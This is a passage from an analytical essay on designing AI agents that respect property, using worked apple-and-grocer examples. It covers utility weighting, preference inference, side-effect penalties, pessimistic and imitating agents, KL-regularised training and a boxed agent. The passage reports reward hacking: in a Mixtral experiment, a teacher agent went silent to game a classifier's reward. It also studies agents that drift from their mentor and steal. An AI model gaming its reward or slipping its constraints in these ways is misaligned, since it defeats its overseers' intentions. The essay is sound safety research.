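Wei Dai suspected that this process was circular. What someone wants when he asks for an apple depends on what he expects the AI to do. That depends on how he thinks the AI will interpret the request, which depends on what the AI believes about his expectations. Freeman replied that the algorithm makes only one pass. Each explanation includes a guess about what the speaker thinks the AI will do, and any further reflection must be part of that guess. The prior favours simple explanations, which keeps this reflection short.

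The agent then compares plans up to a finite horizon. Joshua Fox, another member of the list, suggested discounting the future exponentially instead, so that each year counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before. Freeman replied in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* (2007) that this would remove some odd behaviour but introduce more. Suppose the AI discounts by 10 per cent a year while the economy grows by 20 per cent, and a unit of utility always costs the same amount of money. Money that would buy 100 units today would buy 120 next year, which are worth 108 after discounting. Waiting another year is better still, so the AI puts off all enjoyment while the growth lasts, and the people it serves might not like that. Freeman also didn't know how to limit the agent's search for plans without a finite horizon.

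With a finite horizon, there is still a reason to wait, but the waiting has to end by a set date. The drawback for the grocer is that losses after that date don't count.

### Two weights for each person

Let $\Delta_i$ be the change that a plan makes to person $i$'s estimated utility. The agent multiplies gains by a compassion coefficient $c_i$ and losses by a respect coefficient $r_i$, so the plan's score is

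$$\sum_{i\,:\,\Delta_i>0} c_i\,\Delta_i \;+\; \sum_{i\,:\,\Delta_i<0} r_i\,\Delta_i.$$

Fox did not see why the agent needed both numbers. He argued that the agent could already give different people different weights, so a single weight on each person's utility should cover both helping and harming.

Freeman replied that if the coefficients for respect ($r$) and compassion ($c$) are equal, as Fox proposed, the agent takes from one person whenever someone else needs the thing slightly more. Taking 5 units from one person to give another 20 scores 20 − 5, or +15. Freeman called this "Robin Hood" behaviour and pointed out that it could extend beyond money. If a kidney is worth 150 units to its owner and 200 to a patient, the agent takes the kidney. With respect at 10 and compassion at 1, the first transfer scores 20 − 50, or −30, and taking the kidney scores −1,300. The agent takes something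 from one person for another only if the gain is more than $r/c$ times the loss.

Fox's single weight can't produce this result, because the agent may regard the victim and the beneficiary as equally important. Giving the victim ten times the weight would protect him in this case, but he may be the one who gains in the next, so the extra weight has to be attached to losses rather than to particular people.

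Freeman thought that setting respect below compassion would have "difficult-to-understand consequences" and no apparent use. With respect at 1 and compassion at 2, moving 5 units from one person to another scores 10 − 5, or +5. Moving them back also scores +5 if the agent judges each move afresh, so it could keep moving the same units back and forth indefinitely.

Very high respect leads to inaction, since almost everything harms somebody slightly. Freeman's example is his own breathing, which uses oxygen that others could have had and adds a little to global warming. Suppose a delivery van benefits 50 people by 2 units each, and its noise harms a neighbour by 0.2. The delivery scores 100 − 2 = 98 when respect is 10, but 100 − 200 = −100 when respect is 1,000, so at the higher setting the agent doesn't send the van.

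Freeman therefore wanted the ratio to be as high as possible while leaving the agent willing to prevent most violent crime. He guessed that about 10 would be right. Suppose a mugger would gain 5 units from an attack and the victim would lose 100. Stopping him helps the victim by 100 and harms the mugger by 5, so at a ratio of 10 it scores 100 − 50, or +50. The agent would intervene at any ratio below 20. To find the correct number, Freeman suggested showing the AI videos of violent crime and comparing its estimates of what the victims lost and the perpetrators gained.

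As a result, the more a criminal enjoys a crime, the more the agent protects him. If the mugger gains 15 units instead of 5, stopping him scores 100 − 150, so the agent does not intervene. The coefficients can differ between people, so a designer could lower the mugger's. But the agent would then need a rule for identifying muggers, and to identify thieves it would need a rule for determining who owns what.

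### Whether the grocer gets paid

Suppose a customer sends the agent to get an apple that costs one coin. The apple is worth 10 units to the customer and 0.8 to the grocer, and the coin is worth 1 unit to each of them.

| Plan | Customer | Grocer | Score with respect at 1 | Score with respect at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the apple | +9 | +0.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Take the apple | +10 | −0.8 | 9.2 | 2 |
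| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the agent has no preference between buying and stealing, because the coin is worth the same to whoever holds it. If the customer were poor and the coin were worth 2 units to him, the agent would steal. Raising respect to 10 makes the agent pay, even if nobody is watching. By the earlier definition this is built-in respect, although property appears nowhere in the formula.

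The result depends on treating the purchase as a single event. If the agent scores each half separately, the customer's lost coin counts as −10 and the gained apple as +10, while the grocer's lost apple counts as −8 and the gained coin as +1. Buying then scores −7 and taking the apple still scores 2, so the agent steals it. Fox had asked how the scheme would decide where one transaction ends and the next begins, and hoped that building time into the utility function might help. Discounting doesn't settle this, because both halves of a purchase can happen within the same second.

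If the customer has no money, the agent can only take the apple or do nothing, and it takes the apple because taking it scores 2 and doing nothing scores 0. It would leave the apple alone only if the ratio were above 12.5. This happens even if the customer isn't starving, as long as he wants the apple much more than the grocer wants to keep it, which is true of most things that shops sell.

The scheme also wrongly forbids some acts that violate nobody's property. In the first three rows below, one person loses 5 units and others gain 20.

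| Act | Loss | Gain | Score at 10 to 1 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a coat from its owner for someone colder | 5 | 20 | −30 | 1 |
| Open a cheaper shop across the street | 5 | 20 | −30 | 0 |
| Return a stolen coat from the thief to its owner | 5 | 20 | −30 | 0 |
| Give the grocer's apple to a fainting customer | 0.8 | 100 | +92 | 1 |

All three acts get the same score under these coefficients, although only the first is theft. An agent with these weights would not compete with the grocer or recover his stolen goods for him. It protects whatever people currently have, however they got it. In the last row it does better than V, because it helps the customer without needing an exception for emergencies.

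### An asymmetry that may come from property

Freeman's ratio matches the common moral intuition that harming someone is worse than failing to help him. Most people think that you may not take a stranger's bread, though you need not give him yours, and that you may not put him in danger, though you need not rescue him from it. The judgment about danger looks like a property rule applied to lives and welfare. If a person's life is his own, others may not take it, and they owe him nothing beyond what he already has. The intuition may therefore have grown out of habits of respecting property.

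If that is right, Freeman's coefficients wrongly build the asymmetry into how welfare is weighed. Property lets people who want different things share scarce goods without constant fighting. The rule doesn't depend on measuring what anyone gains or loses, so a rich man's tenth coat is as much his as a poor man's only one. The intuition against taking the coat is then not evidence that losing a unit of welfare is ten times as bad as gaining one is good. An agent that gives losses ten times the weight of gains will act as the rule requires in ordinary cases, but not when the loss is small or the gain is large.

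The intuition has other explanations. A duty to help leaves people much less freedom than a ban on harming, since there is always someone else to help. The effects of hurting someone are also easier to foresee, partly because that person is likely to hit back. The asymmetry isn't universal either. In France, failing to help the victim of an accident can be a crime, and many people think that a starving person may take bread. These explanations account for a graded weight better than a strict rule of property does. A designer can still use Freeman's ratio as a rule about harm, but these explanations give no reason to expect it to protect the grocer's apples.

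Peter, who would have let the AI replace property with something better, objected to the ratio from the opposite side. He thought the scheme adjusted its parameters to match present-day intuitions in special cases, and that a more general method would cope better with conditions nobody has imagined yet.

Freeman's reason for wanting a high ratio is a partial answer, because it concerns conflict more than intuition. He wanted the vast majority of people to be no worse off if someone built the AI and it worked as designed. He expected a Robin Hood AI to make enemies, such as well-informed people who have higher status than their neighbours and value it. They would want to get rid of the AI, and a powerful minority can have good reason to do so even if the AI makes people better off on average.

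The ratio also doesn't rule out all better arrangements. Suppose that under a reform of the property system, 100 people would gain 3 units each and 20 others would lose 5 units each. With equal weights, the reform scores 300 − 100, or +200. With a respect coefficient of 10, it scores 300 − 1,000, or −700, so the agent rejects it. But if each winner gives up 1 unit to compensate the losers, the winners still gain 2 each, nobody loses anything, and the reform scores +200 at any ratio. A high respect coefficient thus steers the agent toward changes that compensate the people they harm. This seems a better reply to Peter than a defence of property as such, although compensation requires the agent to know how much each person has lost.

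### Comparing one person's units with another's

Wei Dai raised a more technical objection. If you add a constant to a person's utility function, or multiply it by a positive number, his behaviour does not change, so we cannot tell from his behaviour how large his units of utility are compared with another person's. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utilities.

Freeman answered that each utility is a whole number with a fixed maximum. If utilities run from 0 to 1,023 for everybody, the agent can take a weighted average across people. Many constants would push a utility above the maximum when multiplied by it, so the explanations that contain them fail and contribute nothing to the result.

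This rules out some scales but leaves many others. Suppose the grocer prefers a coin to an apple and an apple to nothing. Utilities of 12, 11 and 10 explain his choices, and so do 610, 310 and 10. Losing an apple lowers his utility by 1 on the first scale and by 300 on the second, so with respect at 10 the theft counts as either −10 or −3,000. A customer who gains 50 units from the apple gets it on the first scale but not the second. So a respect ratio of 10 tells us little about how the agent will act if the scales might differ by a factor of 300. Only the prior can decide between the scales, and it favors numbers that are easier to write down, for reasons unrelated to the grocer's feelings.

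A designer could go further and give each person the same total range by requiring every scale to run from the worst thing that could happen to that person, at 0, to the best, at 1,023. Someone who assigns 900 units to getting an apple then has only 123 left for his house, his health and everything else. He may get his apple, but the agent will do little to protect the rest. The rule discourages people from exaggerating their wants, but it also gives no extra weight to people who really do feel more intensely.

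The maximum also helps prevent some large thefts. With respect at 10 and compassion at 1, a loss of 103 units counts as −1,030, and no single person can gain more than 1,023. The agent will therefore never take something that valuable from one person to benefit just one other, though it might do so to benefit many people.

Very small losses have the opposite problem. If 1,023 units cover everything that could happen to the grocer, one apple may be worth less than one unit, so losing it may not change his utility. Averaging over many explanations helps, because in some of them his utility is only just high enough to round to its current value, and losing the apple lowers it by a full unit.

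The limit also affects Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven should outweigh any worldly concern. With a maximum of 1,023 units, a one-in-a-million chance of heaven adds at most about 0.001 units, too little to affect a purchase in a shop. Peter quotes Freeman as saying that the outcome would be difficult to predict if heaven and hell entered into a decision about apples. This did not worry Peter. People reason badly about very small probabilities, so he thought they were more likely than a rational AI to be wrong about the wager.

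Freeman also replied to Wei Dai that people compare utilities all the time. Nearly everyone would agree that one person's wish to stay alive tomorrow is stronger than another's wish to eat dinner. If people can make such comparisons, he argued, a computer program can too. That seems right, but it shows only that such a program exists. The agent has to find it by watching people and preferring simple explanations, and there are strong reasons to doubt that this will work.

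### Many explanations of one grocer

The simplest way to infer what people want is to assume that they pursue it perfectly. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* considers a version that looks for the simplest utility function that would explain human behaviour if a clean optimiser such as AIXI were pursuing it. The post concludes that this won't work. AIXI makes no planning mistakes, so any mistake a person makes, such as the grocer forgetting to lock his door, has to appear in the utility function as something he wanted.

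The alternative is to infer both what a person wants and how he pursues it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what he wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair fits if $p(R)$ equals the person's actual policy. For any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. This holds even if the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

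They then ask whether a preference for simple explanations would solve the problem. The table applies their main cases to the grocer.

| Explanation | What the grocer wants | How he chooses | Effect of losing an apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | a living from his shop | plans fairly well, with lapses | harm |
| Indifferent | nothing | would act as he does whatever he wanted | none |
| Greedy | to do exactly what he does at each moment | picks the act he wants most | none |
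| Greedy, reversed | to avoid whatever he does | picks the act he wants least | none |
| Reasonable, reversed | to lose his living | plans as badly as he can for that goal | help |

The least obvious explanation is the greedy one, in which the grocer always does what he wants most at that moment, whether he is selling an apple or shouting when a thief runs off with one. He gets his full reward either way, so under this explanation the theft doesn't harm him.

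Mindermann and Armstrong show that the three middle explanations are all about as short as any explanation can be. Any explanation that fits determines the grocer's behaviour, so a program needs only a short extra instruction to extract that behaviour and a few more to turn it into any of the three. The reasonable explanation has to contain more, because it must specify how far each of the grocer's acts falls short of what he wants. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of product. Reversing the reasonable explanation adds almost nothing to its length, since it only requires putting a minus sign on the planner and another on the reward.

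Parts of this argument are informal. One could contrive a programming language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong also define "reasonable" only as agreeing with human judgement, and they conjecture, but don't prove, that reasonable explanations are always longer. They support the conjecture by noting that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's view changes over time. A reasonable explanation therefore has to contain choices that the behaviour doesn't settle.

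Freeman's speed prior also counts running time, and Mindermann and Armstrong discuss such measures in an appendix. Counting time doesn't obviously help the reasonable explanation, because the indifferent and greedy explanations need little more time than reproducing the behaviour takes, whereas an explanation in which the grocer plans ahead must also compute the planning.

If the agent explained everyone in one of the three middle ways, it would see neither harm nor benefit in theft, and Freeman's agent would have no reason to act. The grocer is in more danger if a designer adds the respect term to AIXI's ordinary reward. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for taking the apple and 9 for buying it, minus ten times the grocer's expected loss. If it is certain of the reasonable explanation, the loss of 0.8 counts as 8, so taking the apple is worth 2 and the agent buys it. If it gives that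 explanation a probability of 5 per cent and the three middle ones the rest, the expected loss falls to 0.04. Taking the apple is then worth 9.6, which is more than buying it, so the agent steals it.

Doubt about whether a person wants something or its opposite has a different effect. Suppose the agent considers the reasonable explanation and its reversal equally likely. If it scores a change under each one and then averages the scores, a change that moves a person by 2 units is either a gain worth +2 or a loss worth −20, for an average of −9. High respect therefore makes this agent leave people alone. If it averages the two utility functions first, they cancel, and the agent is indifferent to everything it does to people.

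The uncertainty matters because the agent could make large mistakes. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for a person. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half of the greatest possible.

Freeman's design separates a person's beliefs from his wants before it looks for an explanation of his behavior, which is more structure than this argument allows for. This can exclude the indifferent and reversed planners if the designer assumes that people competently pursue what they want. But the agent must then explain every lapse by a strange belief or want. If a grocer forgets to lock up, the agent must infer that he thinks the door locks itself or that he doesn't mind being robbed. Allowing for random mistakes helps with a single lapse,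 but if he forgets every evening, the agent will eventually infer that he wants the door open.

Mindermann and Armstrong do not conclude that inference is hopeless, since people routinely judge what others want and their judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they did not get from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. This partly supports Freeman's remark that human beings compare utilities every day. It also means that a designer has to find those assumptions and write them into the agent. For the grocer, one of them might be that people generally want to keep what they own, and a designer who writes that in has put property into the agent by hand.

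### Worse off than what

To apply Freeman's coefficients, the agent must know who has gained and who has lost, which requires a baseline. His examples suggest two different ones. He expected an agent with very high respect to do nothing, which makes sense if the agent compares each person's situation with what it would have been had the agent stood still. But he also thought that an agent with respect and no compassion would probably kill itself if it had a metabolism like his. Under the first baseline, an agent that stands still and breathes harms nobody, so it has no reason to die. Its breathing counts as harm only compared with a world without the agent.

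Researchers on side effects, meaning changes that an agent makes while pursuing some other goal, have studied the choice of baseline more closely. Many of their penalties avoid having to infer what people want. Relative reachability measures how many situations the agent has put out of reach. Let $\rho(s,x)$ be 1 if the agent can get from situation $s$ to situation $x$ at once, smaller if it takes longer, and 0 if it is impossible. With $b$ as the baseline and $n$ as the number of situations, the penalty is

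$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max\big(\rho(b,x)-\rho(s,x),\,0\big).$$

Suppose there are three situations: the apple is on the shelf, in the agent's hand, or eaten. If we ignore small delays, picking the apple up has no penalty, because the agent can put it back. Eating it has a penalty of 2/3, because the agent can no longer reach the other two situations. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent paid, so it discourages the agent from eating even an apple it paid for, and allows it to take a bicycle as long as it could return it.

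Attainable utility preservation, a related method, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them. The penalty applies to increases as well as decreases, so it discourages the agent from gathering resources and power. That would help against an agent that tries to acquire every orchard in the county. But because the method measures what the agent itself could achieve, it can penalise buying an apple as much as stealing one.

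*Be Considerate*, by Alamdari and co-authors, comes closer to the grocer's interests because it makes the agent take account of what other agents will be able to achieve afterwards. If the grocer's prospects are worth 5 before the agent arrives, they fall to 4.2 after a theft and rise to 5.2 after a sale, so the agent can tell the two apart. But a cheaper shop across the street also lowers his prospects, as it does in Freeman's scheme. And if the agent secretly swaps his old scales for better ones, his prospects improve even though he never agreed to the exchange.

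The usual baselines fail in the shop. If the agent compares the present with the moment it started work, it also counts changes that other people make. Customers empty shelves that were full at opening time, so the agent has a reason to turn them away. If it compares the present with what would have happened if it had never acted, the problem of the waiting thief returns, because the agent can stop a burglar from emptying the shop, empty the shop itself, and count no loss to the grocer.

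A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the burglar has gone, the stock is safe, and taking it counts as a loss. This fixes that problem, but it doesn't penalize the agent for keeping borrowed goods. If the agent still has the grocer's ladder on the day it is due back, keeping it is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty is zero every day from then on.

A rule of property would instead use what each person is entitled to as the baseline. A thief isn't entitled to the coat he stole, so taking it from him doesn't count as harming him, and returning it to its owner scores +20 instead of −30. The grocer isn't entitled to his customers, so the cheaper shop also scores +20. Taking the coat from its owner still scores −30. With this baseline, Freeman's weights distinguish the theft from the two acts that resembled it. But to know who is entitled to the coat,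 the agent again needs the ownership clause of V.

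## Agents that avoid what a trusted person would not do

Freeman's weights protect the grocer's property only if somebody writes down who is entitled to what. A designer could instead rely on a person who already knows. An honest shopper pays for apples every day without defining theft, so an agent that does nothing this shopper would refuse to do should not steal either. But the agent has seen only what this trusted person, its mentor, has done, and it has to work out what he would never do.

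### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that has a posterior over world-models, as AIXI does, but doesn't average over them. It starts with the most probable world-model and adds the next most probable until their combined weight exceeds a chosen number $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then picks the policy that does best in the worst of these models:

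$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

$\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models it has collected, and $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the discounted average of future rewards under policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the apple rewards have to be divided by 10.

| World-model | Posterior | Value of paying | Value of stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
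| Theft has no consequences | 0.90 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A guard fines thieves | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| All rewards stop after the first theft | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 |

AIXI would steal, because the average value of stealing is 0.918. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the two most probable models. Stealing has a value of only 0.2 in the worse of them, so the agent pays instead of stealing.

Now suppose the agent learns that there is no guard. The weights of the other two models rescale to about 0.989 and 0.011. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the agent considers only the model in which theft has no consequences, and it steals. With $\beta$ at 0.99, it also considers the model in which rewards stop, so it pays even though it is almost 99 per cent sure that stealing is safe.

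That last model works like the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but a pessimistic agent can respond to it even when the model has a tiny weight. Nobody has to write the model down, because a rich enough set of world-models contains such a model for every event that a program can recognise. The agent still respects property only because doing so is expedient.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs a mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true. It lets the mentor choose if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, suppose the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, the mentor's value is 0.9, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent then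 defers to the mentor with a probability of 15 per cent. It also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent handing over to the mentor falls to zero, and that the agent's own policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's. They give no upper limit on how long this takes.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

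The main safety result covers any event $E$ that has not yet happened, such as the agent carrying an apple out of the shop without paying. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model and $w(\mu)$ its starting weight. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of $\mu$ in which all rewards stop once $E$ happens, with a starting weight of $c_E\,w(\mu)$. Until $E$ happens, both models predict the same percepts, so the copy's weight stays at $c_E$ times the original's. As long as the copy is in the agent's set of models, any policy that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or hands over to the mentor.

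The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, at any point in its life, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

It can be less than 1 because misleading percepts can lower the weight of the true model, which also lowers the weight of the copy.

If it takes 20 extra bits to describe $\mu_E$, then $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Suppose $w(\mu)$ is 0.5, which might be realistic if the mentor has already been making every choice for a long time. To be 99 per cent sure that the agent is never the first to leave without paying, the designer needs $1-\beta$ to be at most about $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

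The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's world-models. It also assumes that some program can determine from the history and the latest action whether $E$ is happening, quickly enough to stay within the computing limits on those models. The designer doesn't have to write this program or even think of $E$. The rewards the agent actually receives must always exceed some small positive number, so even an idle visit to the shop must give a small reward.

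This makes the approach unusually good at stopping detours. The mentor has never paid a boy to fetch an apple, invented a recall or persuaded a council to give away the orchards. Each of these is an unprecedented event with its own $c_E$, so a large enough $\beta$ makes the agent avoid all of them. The agent also gains nothing by manoeuvring the mentor into causing such an event, because $\mu_E$ predicts that rewards will stop no matter who causes it.

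The theorem also applies to harmless events. "Buys a pear" probably takes fewer bits to describe than "pays a boy to steal an apple", so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid paying the boy will probably not buy a pear until the mentor has bought one.

### If the mentor once took an apple with permission

Suppose the grocer once told the mentor to help himself, and the mentor used the agent's arm to take an apple without paying. The event "leaves with an apple it has not paid for" then has a precedent. Rewards continued afterwards, which refutes the model that predicted they would stop. The theorem therefore no longer protects the grocer against that event.

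The event "leaves with an apple that it has not paid for or been offered" still has no precedent. But it takes more bits to describe, because a program that recognises it needs some way to tell what counts as an offer.

| Event | Extra bits | Has it happened? | Largest $1-\beta$ for 99 per cent protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with an unpaid apple | 20 | yes | no protection |
| Leaves with an unpaid apple that nobody offered | 60 | no | about $4 \times 10^{-21}$ |

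The bit counts are invented, but they illustrate that the designer no longer has to write the consent clause of V and instead has to make the agent pessimistic enough for a clause of that length. If $1-\beta$ is $5 \times 10^{-9}$, which was enough before the gift, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about theft without consent.

A cruder event may still protect the grocer. "Leaves with an unpaid apple on any day after the gift" has also never happened, and describing it takes only a few more bits than describing the original event, to specify the date. If the agent's set includes the model in which rewards stop after this event, the agent won't steal, but it won't accept another gift either. Each further gift the mentor accepts refutes one such model, and the next must include a later date. Over many gifts, the agent may come to accept unpaid apples before it has learned to tell a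 gift from a theft.

The same problem arises if an honest mentor uses the agent to fetch apples from his own kitchen, because whether the act is harmless depends on who owns the kitchen.

Some thefts aren't events in the theorem's sense, because an event must depend only on the history and the agent's action. At the roadside crate, for example, no program can determine from the history alone whether the grocer or a prankster wrote the sign. The theorem could still cover "takes from an unattended crate without asking" if the mentor has always asked.

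### Copying the mentor

A designer who only needs an agent to shop as well as the mentor can leave out the reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that only imitates. It has a posterior over the mentor's possible policies, ranks them by weight, and considers every policy whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all the policies ranked at or above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the mentor to choose.

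| | Buys | Leaves | Steals | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible mentor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Another possible mentor | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Imitator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The imitator never steals on its own initiative as long as one policy it takes seriously rules out stealing.

Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency. The mentor recommends restaurants to three clients based on four features, such as whether a restaurant has a Michelin star. A client quits if the pattern of recommendations becomes clearly wrong. The imitator chose between about half a million policies. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients need a recommendation on three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of recommendations.

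If the mentor's true policy is among the policies the imitator considers, with starting weight $w$, then the imitator always takes it seriously with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. When this holds, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the mentor would be in the same situation, so it will never steal if the mentor never would. The probability that the imitator asks the mentor also shrinks over time, in the sense that the expected sum of its cubes is finite.

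The guarantee is much weaker for a mentor who would steal on rare occasions. Small differences in behaviour can add up until the imitator is in a situation the mentor would never have got into, such as being hungry and penniless in a strange town, where the mentor might well steal. A further theorem bounds the probability of any bad event, but only loosely. With 1,000 steps, three possible actions, $\alpha$ at 0.001 and $w$ at 0.1, the bound falls below 1 only if the mentor's own probability of the event has hundreds of thousands of zeros after the decimal point.

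That theorem also assumes that neither the world nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action. This assumption often fails for property. If the grocer gives credit to the mentor but not to a robot, the same action is a purchase when the mentor chooses it and a theft when the imitator does.

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds an imitator from a universal mixture of programs that generate complete histories, including actions. The imitator updates its weights only on how the world responds, so unlike joint AIXI, it doesn't treat the fact that it took an apple as evidence that the apple is free. To act, it draws a program from its posterior and does what that program would do next.

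Ortega compares each of the agent's actions with what the world would have produced instead, such as the mentor's action at the crate. Each time, a coin flip that the agent must not be able to predict decides whether it sees the mentor's action or has to supply its own. Ortega proves an upper bound on the total expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's actions and the mentor's over the agent's whole life.

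If the agent acts as often as it watches, and the shortest program for the world and the mentor together is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the mentor's behaviour is also fully predictable, the agent departs from it at most 693 times on average. That is a strong result for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but all 693 departures could be thefts, and a program for the real world would be far longer. The agent also has no rule for asking for help when it is unsure.

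Because of the coin-flip condition, the theorem doesn't apply if the mentor demonstrates only while the grocer is watching and the agent acts only while the grocer is away. Ortega also shows that people can teach the agent any computable behaviour, so it could learn to shoplift from a thief as readily as it could learn to shop from an honest mentor.

### Close to the copy but far from the person

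Many designers want an agent that does better than its mentor but stays similar to him. A common method is to train an imitator first, and then train an agent for reward while penalising it for diverging from the imitator. This is how developers have usually fine-tuned language models. The agent maximises

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \kappa \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the imitator's policy, $\pi$ is the agent's, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$. For a single choice, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by $e^{R(a)/\kappa}$, where $R(a)$ is the reward for the action, and rescales the results.

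Suppose the imitator buys the apple with a probability of 0.95, leaves with 0.049 and steals with 0.001, and the rewards are the usual 9, 0 and 10. The agent then steals about 0.3 per cent of the time when $\kappa$ is 1 and about 96 per cent of the time when $\kappa$ is 0.1. It steals only because the imitator could not rule out stealing and so gave it a probability above 0. If the designer could use the honest mentor's own policy as $\pi_0$, the probability of stealing would be 0 at any $\kappa$, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

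Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that no amount of training data reliably removes this problem for an ideal Bayesian imitator. Because divergence is asymmetric, the agent can be infinitely far from the mentor even when learning brings the mentor close to the imitator and the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator. For example, if the mentor never steals and the imitator steals 1 per cent of the time, the mentor's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that also steals 1 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the mentor.

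Their main theorem shows how easily an agent can depart from the mentor in a new situation. For each model of the mentor, the imitator's mixture also contains a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, such as the shop installing a new till, and then maximises reward. The variant needs extra code to specify the event, the reward and a search for good policies. If this comes to 40 bits, the variant has at least $2^{-40}$ times the weight of the original. The mentor's past behaviour doesn't reduce this ratio, because both models predicted it equally well.

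When the new till arrives, the imitator must therefore assign at least that much probability to the mentor becoming a ruthless maximiser. An agent that maximises reward from then on diverges from the imitator by at most about 40 bits over the rest of its life, however long that is. Over 10,000 visits, this averages at most about 0.004 bits per visit, so the agent could steal on every visit and still be very close to the imitator on average.

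More data about the mentor helps very little. As the data covers more events, the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The same kind of model, one that changes after an unprecedented event, protects the grocer from the pessimistic agent. That agent avoids the change because its world-models treat it as a disaster. When the change occurs in the imitator's models of the mentor, however, it allows the imitator to steal.

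Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher, giving it more reward when an automatic classifier rated a student's replies as more positive. The original Mixtral model played the student and also served as the policy the teacher had to stay close to. The teacher's total divergence from that policy was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

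With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth half the maximum. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher managed to stay silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in about 89 per cent of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher's in about 85 per cent.

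A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a behaviour that would appear in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers ignore their students in this way even less often. If so, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that had learned from them. The theorem relies on the policies that earn the most reward being generally simple, and the experiment did not test this. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is a much milder failure than theft. But the result supports the claim that an agent can use some of its budget to enter a simple pattern and then continue the pattern using almost no more.

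Using total variation distance, another common measure of closeness, doesn't help. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give the same event. Even if the designer measures this distance from the honest mentor's exact policy, a limit of 0.01 lets the agent become a lifelong thief with a probability of 1 per cent.

Ortega's limit doesn't resolve the objection either, because it concerns the mentor's divergence from the agent, which can be small even when the agent does things the mentor would never do.

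Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a cautious one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor gives it. If the mentor's true policy is among those models, the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the mentor. Any budget on the first then also limits the second, and the agent still cannot do anything the mentor would never do. However, the agent must sometimes ask for help instead of acting, and nobody knows how to build a practical version for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step toward one, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

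### A sealed room

Another way to protect the grocer's property is to remove the agent's incentive to take it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it exchanges text with a human operator who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. Those rewards are already fixed by the time its advice can affect anything outside, so it gains nothing by acquiring property there.

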